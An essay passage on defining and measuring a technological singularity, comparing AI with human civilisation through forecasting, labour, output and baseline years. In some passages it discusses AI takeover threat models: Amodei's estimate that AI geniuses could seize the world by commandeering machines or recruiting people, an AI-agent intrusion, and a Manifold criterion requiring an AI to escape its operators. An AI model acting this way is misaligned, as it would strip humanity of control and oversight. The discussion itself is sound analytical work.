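Putting a probability on the singularity does not define it any more clearly. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), Nielsen multiplied three probabilities: that human-level AI arrives within a century, that it then rapidly improves itself, and that this makes the world "utterly unrecognizable". He thought a reasonable person could reach a figure anywhere from 0.2% to just over 70%. Two people who both said 10% could still disagree, a century later, about whether the world had become unrecognisable.

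Vinge suggested some signs to watch for. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against a singularity if programmers kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic engineering, but that one was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology. AI developers have since roughly made that shift by training neural networks instead of writing out rules. It was a good sign to pick, but it appeared years ago and cannot show when the singularity itself arrives.

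### Testing the forecasters

One way to repair the definition is to measure how well experts predict. Suppose a panel of experts meets every January and gives probabilities for 200 yes-or-no questions, chosen by fixed rules, about the coming year. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The panel's skill is 1 − B/R, where B is its Brier score and R is the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that past frequencies will continue. If B is 0.12 and R is 0.20, the skill is 0.4. The singularity could then be defined as the start of the first three-year period in which skill stays below 0.1.

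This gives a quantity, a threshold and a date, but forecasting skill could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, but it shrank by about 3% because of the pandemic. A long war could make forecasts unreliable for several years in a row. The result also depends on the choice of questions, because the same panel may predict inflation well and inventions very badly.

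A more serious problem is that superhuman AI might make the world easier to predict. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C, which lets people predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. An AI that prevented wars, epidemics and recessions would likewise make many forecasting questions easier. The experts could also ask the AI for its forecasts. Banning such help would keep the human baseline fixed, but the test would then measure only how well people predict without their best source of information.

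### Results that no human understands

The other fix is to count important results that nobody understands. Judges could pick the 100 most important scientific results of each year, wait 12 months, and then test anyone who claimed to understand any of them. The singularity would be the first year in which more than half of the results had nobody who passed.

The date would depend partly on the length of the wait, because understanding can come late. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until 1971. The judges would also have to decide how much a person needs to understand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians understood the strategy, but no one could realistically check every case by hand.

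One successful candidate is enough to show that somebody understands a result, but if every candidate fails, someone who has not come forward may still understand it. The count would therefore tend to overstate the share of results beyond human understanding.

People can also predict things they do not understand. For 70 years, doctors knew that aspirin would ease a headache, but nobody could explain why. Altman mentioned both understanding and prediction in December 2026 when he explained his proposed limit on AI's intelligence. According to Sanders, he wanted the limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people can't understand may be harder to control.

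A regulator enforcing such a limit would need to measure understanding and prediction separately, and neither would guarantee control. For example, someone playing a modern chess engine can predict the result almost perfectly but cannot change it.

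## Measuring AI against the whole of human civilisation

Nobody can build a rocket or develop a vaccine alone. NASA's Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and even simple products depend on the work of many people. When the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, it took him nine months and more than £1,000, and the toaster melted within seconds of being plugged in. An AI only slightly cleverer than the cleverest person might therefore change very little. For this reason, some definitions of the singularity, including one used for a question on the forecasting site Manifold, compare AI with civilisation, meaning all of humanity and its knowledge, tools and institutions.

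This argument is weaker for software than for people, because software is easy to copy. A company with one brilliant AI can run as many copies as its chips allow. If it can run a million, an AI that exceeds one person may soon exceed very large groups. If each copy needs a whole data centre, AI could take decades to go from matching one person to matching civilisation.

### Bostrom's three levels

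In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws a curve of one AI system's intellectual capability over time and marks three levels on it:

- The human baseline is the "effective intellectual capabilities of a representative human adult" who can use the information sources and technology available in developed countries. The "takeoff", Bostrom's name for the transition to superintelligence, begins when the system reaches this level.
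- The civilisation baseline is the "combined intellectual capability of all of humanity".
- Strong superintelligence is a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The takeoff is complete when the system gets there.

Bostrom fixes both baselines at about 2014, when he was writing, so that later human progress does not raise them, though the choice of year raises other problems. His representative adult has a computer, so the human in the comparison may use one. The civilisation baseline includes everyone, which answers Walsh's question about which human a machine must surpass, but it does not specify how to combine eight billion people's abilities into one capability.

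Bostrom's thought experiment about a planet called MegaEarth suggests one way to measure AI against the whole of human civilisation. MegaEarth has our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them live there at once, and Bostrom counts their civilisation as a superintelligence even though none of them is cleverer than the best people here. But he thinks some problems may be too hard for any number of ordinary humans, and he asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*.

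Critics doubted that one system would reach the civilisation baseline soon after the human one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, Hanson's review criticised the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. A comment under the post adds that promising projects often attract more money and effort without growing to rival everyone else combined. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's timetable but doesn't affect his definition.

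Later in the book, Bostrom applies a similar standard to six skills, including hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that an AI's skill counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined skill of the rest of civilisation. This standard is easier to check than the civilisation baseline because a judge can consider one skill at a time.

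### Four readings

"More capable than civilisation" has at least four meanings, and an AI could satisfy any one of them without the others.

| Reading | What the AI must do | An imaginary AI that passes only this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | Solve any problem that humanity could solve with a given time and budget | A machine that can match 10,000 experts working for ten years on any problem, but takes ten years itself and handles one problem at a time |
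| Labour | Supply more cognitive labour than all people together | Twenty billion copies of a competent office clerk, none of which can do original research |
| Output | Produce more goods and services than people do | Robot factories that outproduce the rest of the world using simple software and existing designs |
| Conflict | Prevail against humanity | A military program with a huge bomb on a tripwire, so that nobody dares to stop it |

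The problem-solving machine fails the labour reading because humanity could run thousands of such projects at once. The clerks could not replace the best researchers, and clerical work would be so abundant that an extra hour of it would be worth almost nothing, so they would add much less to output than you would expect from their numbers. People could also cut off their electricity. The factories do little thinking and stop when someone switches them off. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggested the bomb to show that a system could be very powerful without general intelligence.

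Bostrom's phrase "intellectual capability" fits the first two readings better than the others. The problem-solving reading depends heavily on the time and budget allowed, so a definition based on it must state both to have a definite threshold. In ten minutes, people could hardly agree on who should answer a question, so a chatbot would beat humanity on most subjects. With a century and the world's research budget, humanity could do things that no AI of 2026 could match.

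Output is the easiest of the four to measure, but it is hard to divide between people and AI. If an AI manages a factory that people built and maintain, nearly all of the factory's output can be credited to either. Bostrom's crossover has the same problem.

### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave the best-known description of AI on this scale, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius is a copy of one AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The model can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together.

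A million copies of a genius-level AI, each running at ten times human speed, would do as much work as ten million geniuses. Whether that exceeds the whole of human civilisation depends on how the comparison is interpreted.

Amodei expects output to rise less than labour. He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within seconds or days, an extreme view he labels "the Singularity", because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He uses the economists' idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when other resources stay the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from extra pilots. In biology, he expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one.

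Amodei is much less reassuring about conflict. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, who think ten times as fast as people in other countries. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The best counterargument he can find is that the geniuses, being AIs, have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, design new robots, or get people to act for them.

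*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. Davis answered that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The analogy is useful against anyone who treats power as a simple function of intelligence. It fits AI less well because AI, unlike an elephant, can write software, which runs much of the world's machinery. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into a company's computers, but defeating every government is far harder.

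Whoever is right, conflict is a poor test of when a singularity has occurred. The result would depend on who struck first and whether humanity united, and only an actual war would provide conclusive evidence.

### Counting the labour

The labour reading comes down to one multiplication:

labour = copies running × speed × quality per copy

Speed is relative to a person. Quality is the value of the work a copy does in the equivalent of one hour at human speed, relative to an hour of a typical person's work. If 5 million copies run at 20 times human speed with a quality of 0.5, they do the work of 50 million people. The table shows the results of changing each of these invented inputs separately, then all three together. It compares them with 10 million people, roughly the number of working researchers in the world, and with all 8 billion people.

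| Copies | Speed | Quality | Equivalent people | Relative to 10 million researchers | Relative to 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 20 | 0.5 | 50 million | 5 times | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.5 | 10 million | Equal | 0.1% |
| 50 million | 20 | 0.5 | 500 million | 50 times | 6% |
| 5 million | 10 | 0.5 | 25 million | 2.5 times | 0.3% |
| 5 million | 100 | 0.5 | 250 million | 25 times | 3% |
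| 5 million | 20 | 0.1 | 10 million | Equal | 0.1% |
| 5 million | 20 | 2 | 200 million | 20 times | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.1 | 1 million | One tenth | 0.01% |
| 50 million | 100 | 2 | 10 billion | 1,000 times | 125% |

The results in the last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, although no single input changes by more than a factor of 50. In the lower result, AI does a tenth of the work of the world's researchers, and in the higher one it does more work than everyone alive. Counting hours would raise every result further, because a copy can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee works.

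An auditor could get the number of copies and their speed from a company's records. Quality is much harder to measure because it varies from task to task. The same model might be as good as three people at programming and a tenth of a person at negotiation. If it cannot do a task at all, its quality there is zero and a billion copies are no better than one, which was Bostrom's point about the hack writers.

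Even if we could measure labour perfectly, doubling it might not double the number of problems solved. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a computer that becomes twice as fast. It can work out twice as many square roots, but it might be able to predict the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead. Whether it has become twice as intelligent or only slightly more intelligent depends on the task.

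### Research effort that grows 25-fold a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the labour reading to research. It measures AI's research effort by how many additional human researchers, working remotely, would contribute as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, while the computing power available to run them grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI's growth rate would be about 600 times higher.

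This comparison covers only growth rates. A village that triples its population in a year grows far faster than China but remains far smaller. Predicting when AI will overtake people also requires an estimate of AI's current research effort, which depends on the uncertain multiplication above. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that AI starts with 100,000 researchers at the level of human experts. These would soon surpass the world's ten million working researchers and then all eight billion people.

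The next table shows how long that would take at different growth rates. The 25-fold yearly rate continues the trend of early 2025, and the fivefold rate is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative figure for the decade after AI matches human researchers. Yearly doubling is an invented slower case.

| Growth in AI research effort | From 100,000 to 10 million | From 100,000 to 8 billion | Shift in the date if the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 10,000 |
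|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold a year | 1.4 years | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Fivefold a year | 2.9 years | 7 years | 5.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 16 years | 13 years |

At the fastest growth rate, an error as large as the whole range in the labour calculation moves the date by less than three years. The labour reading is therefore closer to well posed than it first appears, provided that growth stays fast. But growth may slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits such as the supply of electricity to constrain the growth of computing power within about a decade.

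They also separate research effort from technological progress. Because ideas get harder to find and people working in parallel often duplicate work, research effort in their model would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, because even their conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold.

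Critics of such forecasts point to experiments that nobody can hurry, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Davidson, expect AI to choose experiments more carefully. They add that AI could replace some experiments with simulations and raise the average rate of progress even if some fields stood still. They say fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of progress while medicine made none. That may be true of the average, but people who care about the singularity because they hope for cures would not regard it as a century of progress.

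### What civilisation could do if it tried

The labour reading requires only a count of people, but the problem-solving reading requires an estimate of what humanity could achieve, and history is a poor guide to that. Before 2020, the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Then several companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. A civilisation baseline drawn from the earlier record would have been far too low. Even the COVID-19 timeline may understate what humanity could achieve, since Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the messenger RNA vaccines in about two months.

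Even that effort involved a tiny share of the world's people. Humanity has never put all its talent and money into one goal, so nobody knows what it could achieve that way. Bostrom's word "combined" could refer to this hypothetical united humanity or to the real one, in which countries compete, firms keep secrets and most problems get little attention. The difference matters a great deal for obscure subjects. If only five people work on a problem, an AI that solves it first has beaten those five but hasn't shown that it could beat ten thousand good researchers with a generous budget.

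Much of civilisation's capability also lies in factories and laboratories, in institutions such as courts and banks that let strangers work together, and in tacit skill, which people have but cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. The laboratories that got one working had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

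A definition must therefore say who may use which tools. If humanity keeps its factories and laboratories while the AI gets only a computer, the AI will meet the definition much later than it would with equal access. Taking the tools away from both sides would also be unfair, because an AI cannot run without chips and power stations. Bostrom avoids part of this difficulty by comparing only intellectual capability, but thinking is hard to separate from tools when a scientist learns mainly by running experiments.

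### What mathematics shows about other fields

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to compare AI with civilisation, because it needs little equipment and has public lists of unsolved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved within six months in 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is at least 68 times the earlier rate. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

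The choice of problems makes this strong evidence. Mathematicians had discussed them for years, so AI was not just solving problems that nobody else had tried. It also did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

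Some of the solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, though, so part of the increase is due to mathematicians using AI, and the count does not compare AI alone with people alone. It also covers only one part of a mathematician's work, solving famous problems, and leaves out inventing theories and asking questions that others work on for a century.

Another set of results shows how much the budget matters. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released 372 results in October. About 63% were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. The paper very roughly estimates that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, enough to pay a mathematician for a few days at most. Humanity would have solved almost none of these problems on that budget. But the model produced results for only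 9% of the list, and mathematicians with a century to work might solve many of the rest. AI has therefore passed the problem-solving reading for a large set of mathematical problems on a small budget, but nobody knows whether it would pass on a large budget.

The success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, five times as high.

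Mathematicians had already asked whether success in one part of their subject would carry over to others. As late as August, AI's greatest successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described efforts to work out what made those problems special. The answer soon mattered less, because by October OpenAI's results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later.

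Other fields may not all follow as quickly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that skill develops only where people get good feedback. Mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters become experts, but stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and people who select job candidates often do not, because they rarely find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Sotala expects AI to depend on feedback in much the same way. Mathematics offers unusually good feedback, since a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof.

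AI research shows how uneven the progress is. The models that failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method had to run long experiments with noisy results, and no program could check whether an idea was right before they tried it.

People also perform worse in fields with poor feedback, which lowers the civilisation baseline there. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted world events more accurately than professional analysts with access to classified information. If a few careful amateurs can beat the professionals, an AI might beat everyone without being very good. The poor feedback that keeps the baseline low would also make it hard to confirm that the AI had done so.

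Solving problems may also take a long time to affect output. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. He has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them, and he adds that people could instead leave understanding and applying them to AI.

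## Which year's civilisation should be the baseline

Humanity's combined capability changes every year, so any comparison between AI and civilisation needs a date. Manifold's *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) has no baseline year. The question resolves when a self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization", which could mean civilisation at that time, either with all its AI or without any, or civilisation in December 2022, when the question was posted.

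### Civilisation with its AI

If civilisation includes AI, then AI can never exceed it, because a part can't be greater than the whole. Suppose people produce one unit of output a year and AI produces 99. AI's output is still less than civilisation's total of 100, even though AI produces nearly all of it. Much the same is true of solving problems, since people who have an AI can always give it the problem, so the AI alone can at best match what they can solve with it.

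Bostrom's test for a "superpower" avoids this problem by comparing one AI with the rest of civilisation, but the rest includes every other AI. If two companies each had a system ten times as capable as all of humanity, each system would be compared with the other system plus humanity, a total of 11 times humanity's capability, and neither would pass. If only one such system existed, it would pass.

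It is also unclear whether an AI should count as part of the civilisation it is compared with. A commenter on Manifold asked how the question would resolve if people kept control of a powerful but passive AI. We normally count an army's weapons as part of its strength, and by that logic an obedient AI adds to civilisation's strength instead of exceeding it.

### Civilisation without AI

Taking AI out of the baseline solves that problem but creates another, because nobody can observe today's civilisation without AI. "Today's civilisation without AI" could also mean either of two things. The first is today's world if every AI system were switched off tonight. Programmers would have to maintain code that AI wrote, and for some months civilisation might well perform worse than it did before AI. The second is a world that never developed AI, where firms would have trained more people and spent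 the data-centre money on something else.

Small comparisons are still possible. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja asks whether AI will outperform most trained people "working without AI assistance" at forecasting geopolitical events. Researchers can settle that by having forecasters work without AI, as long as good forecasters agree to do so.

Programmers have become less willing to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) announced that it was redesigning its trial of how AI affects developers' speed because the data had become unreliable. The trial had begun in August 2025 with 57 experienced developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who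 did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

The ten developers who had also been in METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, now took 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks missing from the new trial were likely the ones AI would have helped most.

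Lower pay also explains some of the refusals, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR judges that higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it can't separate the two effects cleanly. Its timings were also less reliable because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited.

More importantly, these developers were unwilling to work without AI, but they may still have been able to. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which people who take Ubers can still do. The trial is good evidence that the human baseline is getting harder to observe, but weak evidence that developers have lost the underlying skill.

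Medicine offers more direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the drop.

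Asking people to imagine working without AI is less reliable than observing them do it. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answers but did not. METR's own staff, who knew that people in its first trial had overestimated their gains, reported the smallest gains. METR also notes that controlled trials may become more expensive as working without AI requires more extra effort. At $50 an hour, the job that one developer avoided would cost $100 to test with AI and $1,000 without it.

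### Civilisation frozen at one date

A frozen baseline, meaning civilisation as it was at one fixed date, avoids this difficulty because the records already exist. Kwa (2026) starts from such a comparison. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Nobody had to stop using AI to produce that figure, but interpreting it is harder. Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, but only by assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree.

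The bigger problem with a fixed baseline is that ordinary growth eventually exceeds any threshold based on it. At 3% growth a year, world output after n years is 1.03ⁿ times its 2017 level. It would be 30% higher in 2026, which is close to what happened despite the slump of 2020. It would reach 1.97 times the 2017 level in 2040 and pass double the following year. If the singularity were defined as world output at twice the 2017 level, ordinary growth would meet that definition around 2040 even if AI stopped improving.

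The table compares this with an invented world in which growth jumps to 30% in 2030.

| World output relative to 2017 | 3% growth throughout | 3% until 2030, then 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10 times | 2095 | 2037 |
| 100 times | 2173 | 2046 |

A higher multiple distinguishes explosive growth from steady growth more clearly. The explosive world reaches double the baseline only nine years before the steady one, and ten times the baseline 58 years before it. However, people using the tenfold level would have to wait until 2037 to confirm an explosion that began in 2030. Steady growth also eventually reaches any multiple, so a frozen baseline needs a further condition.

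A definition could include a speed condition, such as requiring world output to rise from twice to ten times its 2017 level within ten years. That takes average growth of about 17% a year, so steady growth of 3% would never satisfy it. But the choice of 2017 then matters very little, because a fivefold rise in ten years would be just as remarkable from any other starting point. The condition is effectively a growth threshold like those of Nordhaus and Davidson.

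The other condition is that AI alone must match the civilisation of 2017. "Alone" has to mean that people supply no further labour, because no AI could qualify if it had to do without everything people ever built. This condition does depend on the baseline, and growth in what people produce no longer counts towards meeting it.

A test based on 2017 output gets easier to pass over time. At 3% growth, everything the world produced in 2017 amounts to 68% of world output in 2030, half in 2040 and a tenth in 2095. By the end of the century, AI could pass by doing a tenth of the world's work, which would hardly be a turning point in history. Combining the output threshold with a time limit solves this. Suppose AI must go from producing 1% of the world's 2017 output without human labour to producing all of it within ten years. That requires growth of 58% a year, whereas an AI sector growing at 3%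 would need 156 years.

### The case for 2017

*Attention Is All You Need*, a paper Google researchers published in June 2017, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. At that time, nobody used a language-model assistant to write, program or do research. A 2017 baseline therefore describes what people could do just before language models made human capability harder to separate from AI capability.

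That civilisation did have other kinds of AI. Google had moved its translation service to neural networks in late 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The transformer paper also did not change what humanity could do that year, and it looks like a milestone only in hindsight. Someone who cares about when AI changed human work rather than when researchers invented the method has good reason to pick a later date.

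| Year | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning had barely left the laboratory | It leaves out more of what people achieved without language models |
| 2017 | It is the last year before transformers spread | Neural networks already did some translation and image recognition |
| 2019 | It is the last year before the pandemic, and few people outside research used language models | OpenAI had already released GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs |
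| 2022 | It is the most recent year in which most people worked without chatbots, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November | Programmers could buy the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from June |

The choice of year matters less than these objections suggest. At 3% annual growth, a 2022 baseline is 34% higher than a 2012 one. If AI's output is growing by 30% a year when it reaches that level, the later baseline delays the singularity by about 13 months. The delay would be ten years only if AI's output also grew by 3% a year, and few people would call that a singularity.

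A practical argument for 2017 is that the World Bank chose it as a reference year for its International Comparison Program, which collects prices around the world so that economists can compare what incomes buy in different countries. It did not choose 2012, 2019 or 2022. But 2017 is only one defensible choice. Bostrom used 2014, Kurzweil measured machine intelligence against the human total of 2005, and METR (2026) uses a workday in 2021 as its example of work before AI.

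### The world in 2017

The statistics below give a rough inventory of what AI would have to match. The population figure comes from the United Nations, the output figures from the World Bank and the energy figure from the International Energy Agency. The number of researchers comes from UNESCO but is for 2018, and the number of robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

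| Quantity | World in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Population | 7.6 billion |
| Output at market exchange rates | $80 trillion |
| Output adjusted for price differences between countries | $120 trillion |
| Energy supply | 585 exajoules, an average of 18.5 terawatts |
| Full-time-equivalent researchers | 8.9 million (2018) |
| Industrial robots in use | 2.1 million |

The two output figures describe the same economy, but the gap between them equals about 14 years of growth at 3%, so a definition has to state which one it uses. The quantities also grow at very different rates. The number of industrial robots had doubled by 2023, so the world has already passed a threshold of twice the 2017 stock, while the population has grown by only about 9% since 2017.

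These totals measure civilisation's size better than its abilities, and they best fit the output reading of the four readings of "more capable than civilisation". They leave out skills that people have since lost. In 2017 the last native speaker of Yaghan, a language of Tierra del Fuego, was still alive. Cristina Calderón died in February 2022, and no native speaker is left to judge whether an AI speaks it as well as she did.

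An inventory of 2017 tasks also omits work that did not exist yet, such as making a vaccine against COVID-19 or checking code written by a team of AI agents. An AI could match everything people did in 2017 and still fail at some of the work that matters most today. That is acceptable in a definition meant to date one event, but meeting the definition would not prove that people have nothing left to contribute.

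### Lists of tasks fixed at a date

A fixed list of tasks comes closer to measuring capability than a fixed total does. Forecasters have defined automation this way, by taking all the work people did in 2023 and asking how many fewer hours of human labour it would take to produce the same results, or close substitutes, in a later year. For example, secretaries in 1960 spent much of their time taking dictation and typing letters, while managers now write their own emails. Someone might estimate that 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 has been automated, even though secretaries still exist and do other things.

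AI had little to do with that change, which came mostly from word processors and email. A fixed list of tasks shows that the work has gone but not what replaced it. It also has the same weakness as frozen output. In rich countries, machines long ago took over nearly all the work on a list from 1800, when most people farmed, and no singularity occurred. Deciding what counts as "close substitutes" takes judgement too. An ordering screen in a restaurant is a close substitute for a waiter only if the customer doesn't mind losing the conversation.

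Some questions in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) fix the standard instead of the work. One asked when AI would routinely come up with and prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The word "today" keeps the threshold at the 2016 standard, even if large numbers of AI proofs later make editors more demanding. OpenAI's results of October 2026 probably include many proofs that editors would have accepted in 2016, but OpenAI posed the problems, so the results don't show that AI can come up with such theorems itself.

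Survey respondents were also asked when AI would beat "the best Go players" after practising on no more games than they had played. The question doesn't specify which year's players, and professionals have since improved by training with Go programs, so AI has raised the standard it must meet. Similarly, the survey's main definition of human-level AI requires machines to be "unaided" but doesn't specify whether the human workers may use AI.

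The date of the list also changes how large AI's effect appears. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes. A document always takes an hour, while AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one.

| Task list | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before AI (4 documents, 0.8 code changes) | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
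| Day with AI (4 documents, 4 code changes) | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

If documents and code are equally important to the engineer, the value of a day's work rises by 124%, which is between the two figures. METR shows that this ordering holds generally if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. The old list understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up, while the new list overstates it by including work that nobody would have bothered with before. Economists meet the same problem when they measure inflation with an old or a new basket of goods. A list fixed in 2017 will tend to understate how much AI has added, and by more as people's work changes.

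Even if a list of tasks is fixed, the work within its categories can change when they are broad. Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They used task descriptions, such as preparing memos and reports, from an American database of occupations, and assumed that AI's savings on the requests they saw were the same across the whole category. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people do more of the kinds of memo that AI writes well.

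A more reliable method is to time people on specific tasks and keep the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, with length based for most tasks on how long skilled contractors took. The contractors generally had the same tools as the AI agents, and on some research tasks they could use language models, so this baseline is not wholly free of AI. But the recorded times will stay the same even if nobody is willing to repeat the work. They mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and as of May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Nobody has comparable records for projects that took thousands of people several years, which make up much of what civilisation could do in 2017.

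## Whether a singularity requires action in the physical world

Choosing a baseline leaves open whether AI has to use its advantage over it. On Manifold, the commenter who asked about a "powerful, but passive AI" meant a system that could not rewrite its own ethics module or leave the computer its operators ran it on. The commenter called this "a superhuman pet" and thought it would be more like a much better Google than a singularity. To the commenter, an AI that escaped its restraints would count as a singularity even if it was benevolent, because people would have lost control of it. Someone who appears to be the market's creator replied, "Yes, a runaway singularity is required for resolution."

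This rules out the pet, but only by adding a requirement for loss of control, which is separate from both capability and impact. An AI could escape its operators and then do very little. Conversely, the market would stay open even if people used an AI they fully controlled to rebuild the world's industry within a decade.

### Would action follow soon?

One reason to define the singularity by capability alone is that capability determines what can happen next. People often date the atomic age from 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, rather than from the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. If an AI that outclassed humanity would change the world within weeks, nobody would need to argue about whether to date the singularity from the AI's capability or from its effects.

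In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects a longer delay but thinks it hardly matters. He points out that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years of adoption are "a rounding error". He also doubts that laws could prevent the change, because factories would move to a neighboring state if one American state banned robots, and China might keep using robots even if the United States gave them up.

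The delay matters little to a forecaster, but it matters to someone who has to say whether the singularity has happened yet. The two definitions would give that person opposite answers for as long as the delay lasts, which can be a long time. For example, British Airways and Air France began flying passengers at twice the speed of sound on Concorde in 1976. The plane burned a great deal of fuel, and many countries banned its sonic boom over land. It last flew in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

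The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps for themselves and may eventually lead to software tailored to every user.

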